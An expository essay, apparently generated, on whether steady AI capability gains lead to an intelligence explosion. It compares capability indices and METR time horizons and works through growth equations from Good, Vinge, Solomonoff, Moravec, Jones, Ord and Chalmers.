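# Does steady AI progress lead to a singularity or to a gradual displacement of human abilities?

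## What the question is and what "linear" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Several groups have tried to measure this improvement by giving each model a single score, and on the best-known of these scores the leading models gain a similar number of points each year. But the money and computing power that go into the models grow exponentially, multiplying by a similar factor each year.

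People who accept both facts draw different conclusions. Some hold that a process which needs rapidly growing inputs to deliver steady gains will never run away. Others think a runaway could still start once AI systems do most of the research on their own successors. Still others consider the runaway a side issue, because steady improvement is enough for machines to surpass people in one field after another. These writers disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use "singularity," "linear" and "displacement" to mean different things.

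### Good, Vinge and the singularity hypothesis

The British statistician Irving John Good set out the argument for a runaway in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

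Good's argument doesn't establish how much better each successor is or how long each one takes to build. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the kind of growth depends on both. Good also started from a machine that already beats everyone at everything, while the current debate starts earlier, with AI systems that do some of the work of AI research. Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. In that broad sense, recursive self-improvement is already under way, but that alone doesn't show whether an explosion will follow.

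The mathematician John von Neumann used the word "singularity" in the 1950s, according to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, for a point at which ever faster technological change would end human affairs as people knew them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, attributed the singularity specifically to the creation of intelligence greater than human. He described the result as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules," and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

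Vinge based that forecast on computer hardware, which had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. He extended the curve to the point where machines would overtake people, and he expected runaway progress only after that point. A steady trend before then is therefore no evidence against his forecast.

Philosophers have since turned these ideas into a testable claim. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes it as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, leading to a break in human history after which machines largely decide what happens to people. Most defenders have in mind machines several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. David Chalmers compares the gap to the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. Below, "singularity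 hypothesis" means the claim that self-improving AI will quickly reach that level of intelligence, which Thorstad rejects.

Fast progress alone does not amount to an intelligence explosion, because progress can be very fast and still keep the same pace from year to year. The economist Noah Smith points out on his blog Noahpinion that within three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion.

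Progress accelerates when its pace rises, but whether the pace is rising depends on whether growth is measured in absolute or relative terms. If some measure of intelligence goes from 1 to 2 to 3 in successive years, its absolute growth is constant at one unit a year. If it goes from 1 to 2 to 4, its absolute growth doubles, while its relative growth is constant at 100 percent a year. Exponential growth therefore accelerates in absolute terms but not in relative terms. Thorstad notes that it may also be too slow for an intelligence explosion, since a quantity that doubles every two years still needs twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most writers on the subject have something faster in mind.

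A finite-time singularity is the extreme case, in which a quantity in a growth equation passes every finite level before some fixed date. A well-known 1960 model had world population becoming infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed instead. Ord doubts that anyone who models AI this way expects a real infinity, since something will stop the process first. The equation may still describe a long period of steep growth before then. Someone can therefore expect a singularity in Vinge's sense and reject the finite-time kind.

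### How a model gets a score

Researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, observes that the best models reach nearly full marks on a benchmark within one to three years, so no single benchmark is useful for long. A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model.

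The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks. If many models have taken the same two tests and nearly all of them did worse on the second, the second is harder, and a model that has taken only that test can still be placed on the same scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's index value to its expected test score, and it estimates the values and the curves together. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. The scale has no maximum and no meaningful zero, so differences in ECI points between models are meaningful, but percentages such as "10 percent more capable" are not.

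Epoch compares the index in this respect to the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. The gap between two players' ratings predicts their average score against each other, with a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. In the usual version, a player who is *d* points ahead expects an average score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points gives the stronger player an expected score of 64 percent, a lead of 200 gives 76 percent and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change none of these predictions. Under the formula, a steady gain in rating produces exponential growth in the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's. Each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten, so a program that gains 100 points a year against a fixed opponent improves the ratio by almost 80 percent every year.

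A time horizon puts capability in units that people know from daily life. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines it as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. METR has a suite of about 230 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person seconds, others most of a working day or more. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks under the clock and estimates the times for the rest. It then runs each model on each task several times and fits a curve, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives as

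$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half when its input is zero, which happens when *t* equals *h*. So *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work alone. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

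### The same rise on two scales

In Epoch AI's data, the ECI rose 24.2 points from GPT-4 (125.8) to GPT-5 (150.0), which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists a 50 percent time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 61-fold increase, or about 5.9 doublings. The ECI therefore rose about 4 points for each doubling of the time horizon.

The first 4 points of that rise count as much on the index as the last 4, but the first doubling added 3.5 minutes to the horizon and the last added more than 100. If the index rises linearly and the number of points per doubling stays the same, the horizon grows exponentially. The same models' progress over the same months can therefore be called linear or exponential, depending on the measure.

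The models in between allow a rough check. The last column of the table gives the horizon each model would have if the horizon doubled with every 4.1 points of ECI from GPT-4 onward.

| Model | ECI | 50% time horizon, METR, January 2026 | Horizon at one doubling per 4.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 3.5 min | 3.5 min (start) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 60 min | 53 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.1 | 101 min | 66 min |
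| o3 | 147.1 | 121 min | 131 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.6 | 320 min | 201 min |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 214 min | 214 min (end) |

Two of the four models fit closely. The other two, Anthropic's Opus models, have horizons about one and a half times as long as expected from their index values. Some scatter is to be expected because METR's tasks are mostly technical work on computers, while the index covers a wider range. The figure of 4 points is also only an average.

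The figure of 4.1 points per doubling is also uncertain. It uses METR's values from January 2026, and in March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed earlier ones less. Taking the full 20 percent off GPT-5 alone would raise the figure to 4.3. The choice of tasks matters more. With METR's previous task suite, the two horizons were 5.4 and 138 minutes, which gives about 5 points per doubling, the same figure Epoch AI reported when it launched the index. Pairing the opposite ends of METR's error ranges for the two models in the January table gives anything from 3 to 6, but the pattern remains exponential in all of these cases.

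The data cannot settle which scale is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, found a linear rise in capability over time. Its method used no information on dates or computing power, so it did not assume a linear trend. But the method does determine what counts as an equal step, through the shape of the curves that link capability to test scores. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) makes the related point that a difficulty scale inferred from AI results has arbitrary units, and that METR's main idea was to tie such a scale to human working time. Human time has a true zero and allows ratios, but that does not establish that a two-hour task is twice as hard as a one-hour task.

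The choice of scale affects the puzzle. Exponentially growing inputs seem to bring poor returns when output is measured by an index that grows linearly, but if output is measured by time horizon, it grows exponentially too. A straight line on the ECI is also little evidence about whether AI will become "orders of magnitude more intelligent," because the index does not measure ratios of intelligence. A sudden change of pace shows up as a bend on both scales. A finite-time singularity would also show up on both, because if a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, so does its logarithm.

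### Three senses of displacement

When people say that AI will displace human abilities, they may mean that machines outperform people at a task, that people lose paid work, or that people lose the skill itself because they no longer practice it or never learn it.

Any of these can happen without the others. A machine can outperform people at a task while their jobs continue, because those jobs include other work. METR denies, for similar reasons, that an AI system with an eight-hour time horizon could automate all jobs. It bases its task times on people who, like new hires, start without background knowledge of the work, whereas an experienced employee knows the project. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, but most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

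Paid work can disappear without any machine doing it better. An automated telephone menu may serve callers worse than a receptionist did and still replace the receptionist, because it costs less. People can also lose skills while keeping their jobs. For example, a taxi driver who follows a navigation device every day may forget how to find the way without it.

Whether machines outperform people also depends on the domain, which one overall score can't show. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to place people and models on the same scale. Most people score almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse pattern. No single ranking can put both results in the right order, so the post uses four separate scales. Machines can therefore pass people in one domain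 years before another, and the original Epoch Capabilities Index would show neither event because it doesn't include people.

### Four positions

The technology writer Ramez Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas doubt that an intelligence explosion is near or likely. Their main reason, as Noahpinion summarizes it, is diminishing returns, meaning that each gain in AI capability takes more research, computing power and money than the last. Naam adds that AI still automates only short pieces of the research process and that he sees no acceleration yet. The strong form of this position is that a singularity is ruled out altogether, because AI progress has been steady even though the inputs to it have grown explosively. This assumes that returns will keep diminishing fast enough when AI systems supply the research labor.

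The opposing camp disputes that assumption. It argues that as long as people do most of the research, the record shows how fast human researchers improve AI, but little about AI systems that improve their successors. Steady progress now could then be followed by an explosion later, as Vinge also thought. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes at length, offers mathematics as a precedent. Models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 were solving famous open problems a few years later. The precedent applies only as far as AI research resembles mathematics in the ways that made this possible. Patel thinks it does, because in both fields answers can be checked and a system can practice thousands of times.

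Smith considers the dispute less important than both sides do. He argues that at the present steady rate, AI will exceed people in most domains within a fairly few years, with or without an explosion. He also expects steady gains in capability to change the economy unevenly. A technology usually has little effect on a given kind of work until it is good enough to be worth adopting, and then the change starts and finishes quickly. He cites studies of electrification and of computer-controlled machinery. On this view, steady progress displaces people through a long series of rapid changes, each in a particular kind of work. Vinge also expected automation to reach higher and higher-level jobs, but he saw this as a symptom of the approaching singularity, while Smith's account doesn't require one.

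Progress could also level off or stay narrow. Vinge described a scenario in which hardware trends flatten because nobody manages to automate the increasingly complex design work, leaving very powerful machines but no runaway progress. Thorstad warns that many quantities, such as population, grow explosively for a while and then settle. METR reports no slowdown in its time horizons, but the early part of a curve that later flattens looks just like exponential growth, so its data cannot rule out a later plateau. As for narrow progress, METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and it found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. If the gains stay concentrated in work that a computer can score, an index built from such work could keep rising for years while people remained better at much of the rest.

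## What the growth equations require for a singularity

Every argument for an intelligence explosion relies on feedback: better AI speeds up the research that leads to still better AI. Economists usually describe feedback of this kind with a differential equation, which links the pace at which something grows to the level it has already reached. The most common one in work on AI, and the one from which Ord starts, is

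$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here *A* is some measure of AI capability, *dA/dt* is the amount *A* gains per year at a given moment, and the constant *k* scales that pace. The returns parameter *r* sets how strongly the pace depends on *A*. Doubling *A* multiplies the pace by 2^*r*, so the pace stays the same at *r* = 0, doubles at *r* = 1, and is multiplied by 2.8 at *r* = 1.5.

If *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 per year, *A* initially grows at 0.5 units per year, whatever the value of *r*.

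| Years | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 2.95 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |

After one year the four paths are still close together. At *r* = 0 the growth is linear, so the first doubling takes two years and the next one four. At *r* = 1 it is exponential, and every doubling takes 1.39 years. At *r* = 1.5 the solution is

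$$A(t) = \frac{1}{(1 - t/4)^2}$$

and the bottom of the fraction reaches zero at year four, where the curve has a vertical asymptote. The first doubling takes 1.17 years and each later one takes 71 percent as long as the one before it, so an endless series of doublings fits into four years. This is a finite-time singularity.

Starting from *A* = 1, any *r* above 1 gives a singularity after 1/(*k*(*r* − 1)) years. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) observed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the date moves further into the future as the exponent approaches 1, but never disappears. At *r* = 1.01 the singularity in the example is 200 years away, and after three years *A* is 4.53, compared with 4.48 under exponential growth. So an *r* above 1 is enough for a singularity, but not necessarily one within the lifetime of anyone alive today. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*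 (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a forecast allows *r* to lie anywhere above 1, including arbitrarily close to it, the average waiting time is infinite, even though a singularity is certain.

### Jones's model with AI researchers

The equation doesn't explain where *r* comes from. Most recent work on AI takes its explanation from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 proposed a model of technological growth in which research has diminishing returns:

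$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

*A* is now the level of technology, *L* the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.6 and the number of researchers stays the same, doubling *A* raises the yearly gain by only 32 percent, so the percentage growth rate falls by about a third.

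With a fixed number of researchers, then, growth is slower than exponential. Jones explained the exponential growth of technology by the growth of the research population. Dividing his equation by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which stays constant only if *L*^λ grows as fast as *A*^β. If the number of researchers rises by *n* percent a year, technology's growth rate therefore settles at λ*n*/β percent. With the values above, technology grows 4 percent a year when the number of researchers grows 3 percent a year. As long as people do the research, the model produces steady progress with exponentially growing inputs.

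AI changes the equation because researchers no longer have to come from population growth. Ord, following Tom Davidson and colleagues, lets *A* stand for the computational efficiency of AI, meaning the amount of research work that a given amount of computing power can do. The AI workforce is then the computing power *C* multiplied by its efficiency, or *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

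$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If *C* stays fixed, this is the original equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β, which is 1.2 in the example. Doubling *A* still makes ideas harder to find but also doubles the number of AI researchers, and together these effects multiply the pace by 2.3. Each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the singularity comes after 7.7 years.

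A finite-time singularity can therefore occur despite both kinds of diminishing returns. It requires only that λ exceed β, so that the extra labor from a gain in efficiency more than makes up for the added difficulty. This weakens the simplest argument against an explosion, because steady progress's need for ever more researchers and money shows that β is above zero, not that it is above λ. Past data can help compare the two, since technology in Jones's steady state grows λ/β times as fast as the research workforce. If efficiency has grown faster than the workforce behind it, λ is larger than β.

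In some work, including that of Li and colleagues and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), *r* instead stands for this ratio, λ/β. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but the values of *r* differ. The DeepMind paper uses Davidson's term "software-only singularity" for the case with fixed computing power, and it calls the evidence inconclusive on whether returns are high enough.

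The amount of computing power affects only the constant in front, not *r*, so adding or removing chips just moves the date. Li and colleagues find the same for a developer that permanently diverts a fixed share of its AI workforce to other work, such as safety research. To prevent the singularity in their model, the diverted share would have to keep rising as AI improves.

Replacing *L* with *CA* also leaves people out, so the model describes a time when AI does all of the research. Because *A* measures efficiency, a singularity in this model would mean an unlimited number of AI researchers, each no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labor explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since such a workforce could also try to make its members more intelligent.

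### Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

Computer scientists wrote similar equations well before economists began studying the subject. Ord gives a simplified version of a model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over improving them. After the first doubling, the AI engineers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it half a year, and so on. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years.

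The original model, which Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out in more detail, has the cost of computing halve every four years as long as only people work on it. Spending on AI then adds artificial computer scientists to the human ones:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = 0.173\,c$$

In these equations, *c* is the size of the whole research community, with the human community counted as 1, *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* is the rate of spending. If prices never fell, a year's spending at *R* = 1 would buy AI equivalent to the entire human community. The community becomes infinite for any positive *R*, after roughly four and a half years at *R* = 1, eleven at 0.1 and twenty-one and a half at 0.01. A budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times as long, because the community's growth depends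 mostly on falling prices.

Solomonoff expected growth by a factor of at least 100 rather than an infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid near them. He considered the critical assumption to be that computing costs would keep falling, since past falls had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

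Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started from knowledge, *W*, and computer speed, *V*. He assumed that every new idea multiplies speed, so that *V* = exp(*W*). People working alone add knowledge at a constant rate, which makes speed grow exponentially. Once computers contribute in proportion to their speed, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = 1 + V$$

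Knowledge then rises in what looks like a straight line for a long time before it curves upward and reaches a singularity. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, knowledge is growing only 5 percent faster than the human pace about nine years before the singularity, and 58 percent faster about three years before it.

Moravec called the assumption *V* = exp(*W*) "surely too optimistic," because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He found that a singularity still occurs if speed grows with the square of knowledge, but that growth is only exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) used the proportional version, with *V* = *c*₁*W* and *dW/dt* = *c*₂*V*, which gives exponential growth. According to Ord, Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because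 he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Moravec's and Kurzweil's models differ only in how much speed each piece of knowledge adds, which nobody had measured.

### What a straight line on an index can rule out

Moravec's *W* is the logarithm of computer speed, so his model also shows how a runaway looks on a logarithmic index. In general, if an index *B* is the natural logarithm of *A*, then the equation *dA/dt* = *kA*^*r* becomes

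$$\frac{dB}{dt} = k\,e^{(r-1)B}$$

At *r* = 1 the exponent is zero and the index gains *k* points every year, so a straight line on the index means exponential growth in *A*. In the example with *r* = 1.5, the index starts at 0 and reaches 0.58, 1.39 and 2.77 after one, two and three years. It curves upward much less sharply than *A* does, but still becomes infinite at year four. With *r* = 0.5, the index reaches 0.45, 0.81 and 1.12 over the same three years, and its growth slows.

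An index that rises in a straight line forever has a finite value on every date. If each of those values corresponds to a finite *A*, then *A* is also finite on every date, and neither scale has a finite-time singularity. But some scales reach infinity at a finite index value. Suppose an AI system completes 50 percent of its tasks correctly and gains 10 percentage points a year. Its success rate reaches 100 percent after five years. Its average number of tasks per failure starts at 2, reaches 10 after four years and becomes infinite after five. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term physicists use for infinities that come only from the choice of measure. He suggests that METR's time horizon is a measure of this kind. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sort of task METR uses, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

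Growth that has been linear so far is much weaker evidence against a singularity than growth that stayed linear forever would be. In Moravec's model, for example, knowledge grows almost linearly until about a decade before it runs away. Extrapolating a steep curve is no safer. The 1960 population model fitted two thousand years of data, as Li and colleagues recall, but its forecast failed.

Applying these equations to AI requires deciding what *A* measures, and Ord sees two obstacles. First, researchers disagree about what intelligence is. Most benchmarks measure what a system can do, while the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, or capability per unit of data or computing power. Second, even if researchers agreed on a ranking of all AI systems, they would still have to choose a scale. The ECI has no built-in link to research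 efficiency, so its slope doesn't determine *r*.

Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't affect the test for a singularity. Ord extends this to any two measures that he calls "similar," meaning that neither can grow without bound unless the other does. But a narrow measure and a broad one may not be similar. With unlimited computing power, AI systems might solve everything in fields where a computer can check the answers and still do poorly where no program can rate the result. The narrow measure would then have a singularity, but the broad one would not.

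### Growth between exponential and singular

In the equation with *kA*^*r*, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. He replaces *kA*^*r* with an unspecified function *f*(*A*) and asks how long *A* takes to become infinite. Each small gain *dA* takes *dA*/*f*(*A*) years, and adding these times up gives

$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

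Provided that *f*(*A*) is always positive, there is a singularity if this sum is finite and none if it is infinite.

The function *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A* gives an infinite sum, so *A* is finite on every date, even though it grows faster than any exponential. The solution is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. If *A* starts at 10, it passes 500 after one unit of time and 24 million after two, and it has 21 digits after three. Moravec found nearly the same case in 2003 and noticed that squaring the logarithm produces a singularity.

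Ord thinks *A* log *A* could arise if the two factors have different sources. For example, *A* could be the number of AI researchers, each of whom could become slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn from each other. But he admits that the zone is narrow, since a little more duplicated effort or difficulty in finding ideas would push growth below it. The case for growth without a singularity becomes much stronger once the model includes the time it takes to build each AI system.

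### Why generation time has to shrink

A differential equation assumes that every gain in capability speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to train, test and deploy a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord therefore lets capability rise in steps, so that each system's level is the previous level plus a gain that depends on it:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

If *f*(*A*) = *A*² and *A* starts at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. The step-by-step version, which adds *A*² at each step, gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each step takes a year, AI improves more than three-million-fold in five years, but there is never a singularity, because only a finite number of steps happen before any date and each adds a finite amount.

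This is why the generation time, the length of one trip round the loop, matters so much. If *T*ₙ is the time that the *n*th generation takes, Ord's singularity theorem holds that *A* has a finite-time singularity if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad A_n \text{ grows without bound}$$

The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations occur before any given date, so *A* is still finite then. If *A* has a ceiling, even infinitely many generations cannot raise it above that ceiling. If the times have a finite sum and *A* has no ceiling, *A* passes every level before that total time has elapsed.

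Solomonoff's series meets the condition on time, because 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4. If generation times shrink towards zero more slowly, their total may not be finite. For example, if the *n*th generation takes 2/*n* years (2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on), a thousand generations take about 15 years and a million take about 29, and the total has no upper limit. A fixed minimum generation time, however short, also rules out a singularity.

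The theorem classifies growth by its final behavior, which can be a poor guide to its speed along the way. Ord compares two extreme cases to show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, the generation time is 1/*n* years and each generation multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. This never produces a singularity, but starting from 1, *A* has more than 600 digits after four generations, or about two years. In the second, the generation time is 1/*n*^1.01 years and the *n*th generation adds just 1/*n* to *A*. This produces a singularity after about a hundred years, but *A* gains only about 14 in the first thirteen and a half years.

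Li and colleagues reach the same result with a continuous equation in which AI systems begin to contribute to research only after a fixed delay. In their model, any fixed delay prevents a finite-time singularity, no matter how high the returns. With illustrative values that would produce a singularity after 19 months if there were no delay, a three-month delay leads to growth that is again doubly exponential, with the logarithm of *A* doubling about every six months. They caution that the result depends on where the delay enters the equation and does not cover systems that also have an instantaneous feedback channel.

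Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, even ignoring the physical limits on making chips. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but a better training method takes months to develop and a new way of making chips can take decades. He expects the fast improvements to run out quickly if the slow ones don't keep up. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is linear if each generation adds the same amount and exponential if each adds the same percentage.

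From this he sketches a plausible course for an explosion. It starts with exponential growth at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher speed, and finally levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. The equation with *r* above 1 may describe part of this course well, but the course includes no singularity. Ord does not find this reassuring, because if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, society would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

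### How early the data could tell

Growth rates can keep increasing without a singularity, so increasing rates are not a sign of one. If *A* grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on, it follows roughly e^(0.05*t*²), which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of the process, so Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm one or rule it out without strong assumptions about the formula. He still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against.

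Even distinguishing acceleration from steady exponential growth takes time. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it happens and knows both the original rate of progress and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. If *r* is 1.39 and each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs about eight doublings to tell the two apart with a 5 percent error rate, according to their formula. By then, only about a tenth of the original expected time to the singularity is left. If each improvement is only 5 percent, the observer needs about 45 of them, a ninefold gain, and more than 40 percent of the expected time is left. Real observers know much less and see only occasional model releases and benchmark scores.

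It may therefore be better to measure the feedback itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where it is the number of new infections that each infection causes. His version is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

where *a* is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. He measures capability by the logarithm of the fall in the cost of a fixed set of research tasks. On that scale, and if no benefit is lost along the way, his number is the same as λ/β in Jones's model. Above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and below 1 its effect dies out.

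In Burtsev's model, more money or staff speeds up progress without changing ℛ, so AI can improve quickly when ℛ is below 1 and at an unremarkable pace when it is above 1. However much research a developer does, an extra gain can grow at most by a factor of ℛ in each development cycle, so at ℛ = 1.5 and two cycles a year it grows at most 2.25-fold a year. ℛ can fall below 1 again as a line of research runs out of ideas. It can also be below 1 inside every company but above 1 for the whole industry, if companies learn enough from each other's improvements. The other quantity in the loop is generation time, and Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report it, especially for training new models.

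## Philosophical arguments about self-improving machines

In the growth equations, an explosion depends on whether better AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. Philosophers have tried to settle or narrow this question by argument. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning about ultraintelligent machines into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails.

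### The argument in three premises

Chalmers calls an artificial system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++," or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In simplified form, his premises are:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
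3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.

All three come with the condition that no "defeater" intervenes. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected to the second argument on the grounds that intelligence may evolve extremely rarely. Anyone who asks how easily it evolves necessarily lives where it did, so human existence is weak evidence that the process is easy. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered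 26 commentaries on his article, and from then on he gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role.

The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Brain simulation has a similar weakness, because beyond a certain point, simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make the simulation more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

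The third premise describes the intelligence explosion. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creators by some ratio, and every system can create a successor that is more intelligent by at least the same ratio, enough generations will lead to AI++. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

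If each system is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. But if the gains shrink from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total increase stays below 22 percent however many generations follow. Chalmers recognized that such diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious threat to his thesis. He pointed out that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Even this narrower thesis covers designers far more capable than any that have existed.

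The proportionality thesis also doesn't specify how many years each generation of systems takes. To get from AI+ to AI++ "soon," Chalmers adds the assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. Ord expects developers to need time to train and test each system, which counts against this added assumption even if the proportionality thesis is true.

### Explosions without a measure of intelligence

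Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity comparable across people and machines. Chalmers therefore offers a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It assumes that some ability, *G*, amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more still. It also assumes that some ability people care about, *H*, rises when *G* rises far enough. For example, *G* might be programming and *H* some kind of reasoning.

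An explosion in programming ability could then happen without similar growth in other abilities. Chalmers considers it an open question how closely different abilities go together, and he expects the link to be stronger for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. He adds that the link can be indirect, because a brilliant designer that is not good at *H* may be able to build other systems that are. He thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines will choose not to build the next system.

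Chalmers also concedes that the argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If it works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as the logarithm of the first. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) raises the same point as an objection. To address the problem, Chalmers allows only measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence reasonably well. This keeps the conclusion from becoming trivial, but the proportionality thesis is about percentage differences in intelligence, and intuition gives little guidance on whether one machine is 10 or 20 percent more intelligent than another.

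The economist Robin Hanson objected instead that the conclusion was too weak to matter. Average IQ scores rise by about three points per decade and culture keeps developing, so he thought ordinary progress would lead to vastly greater intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that three points per decade come to only 90 points in 300 years, which might be enough for AI+ but not AI++.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

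Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) separates the effort that goes into improving a machine from the difficulty of improving it. As Thorstad presents the account, intelligence *I* grows at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

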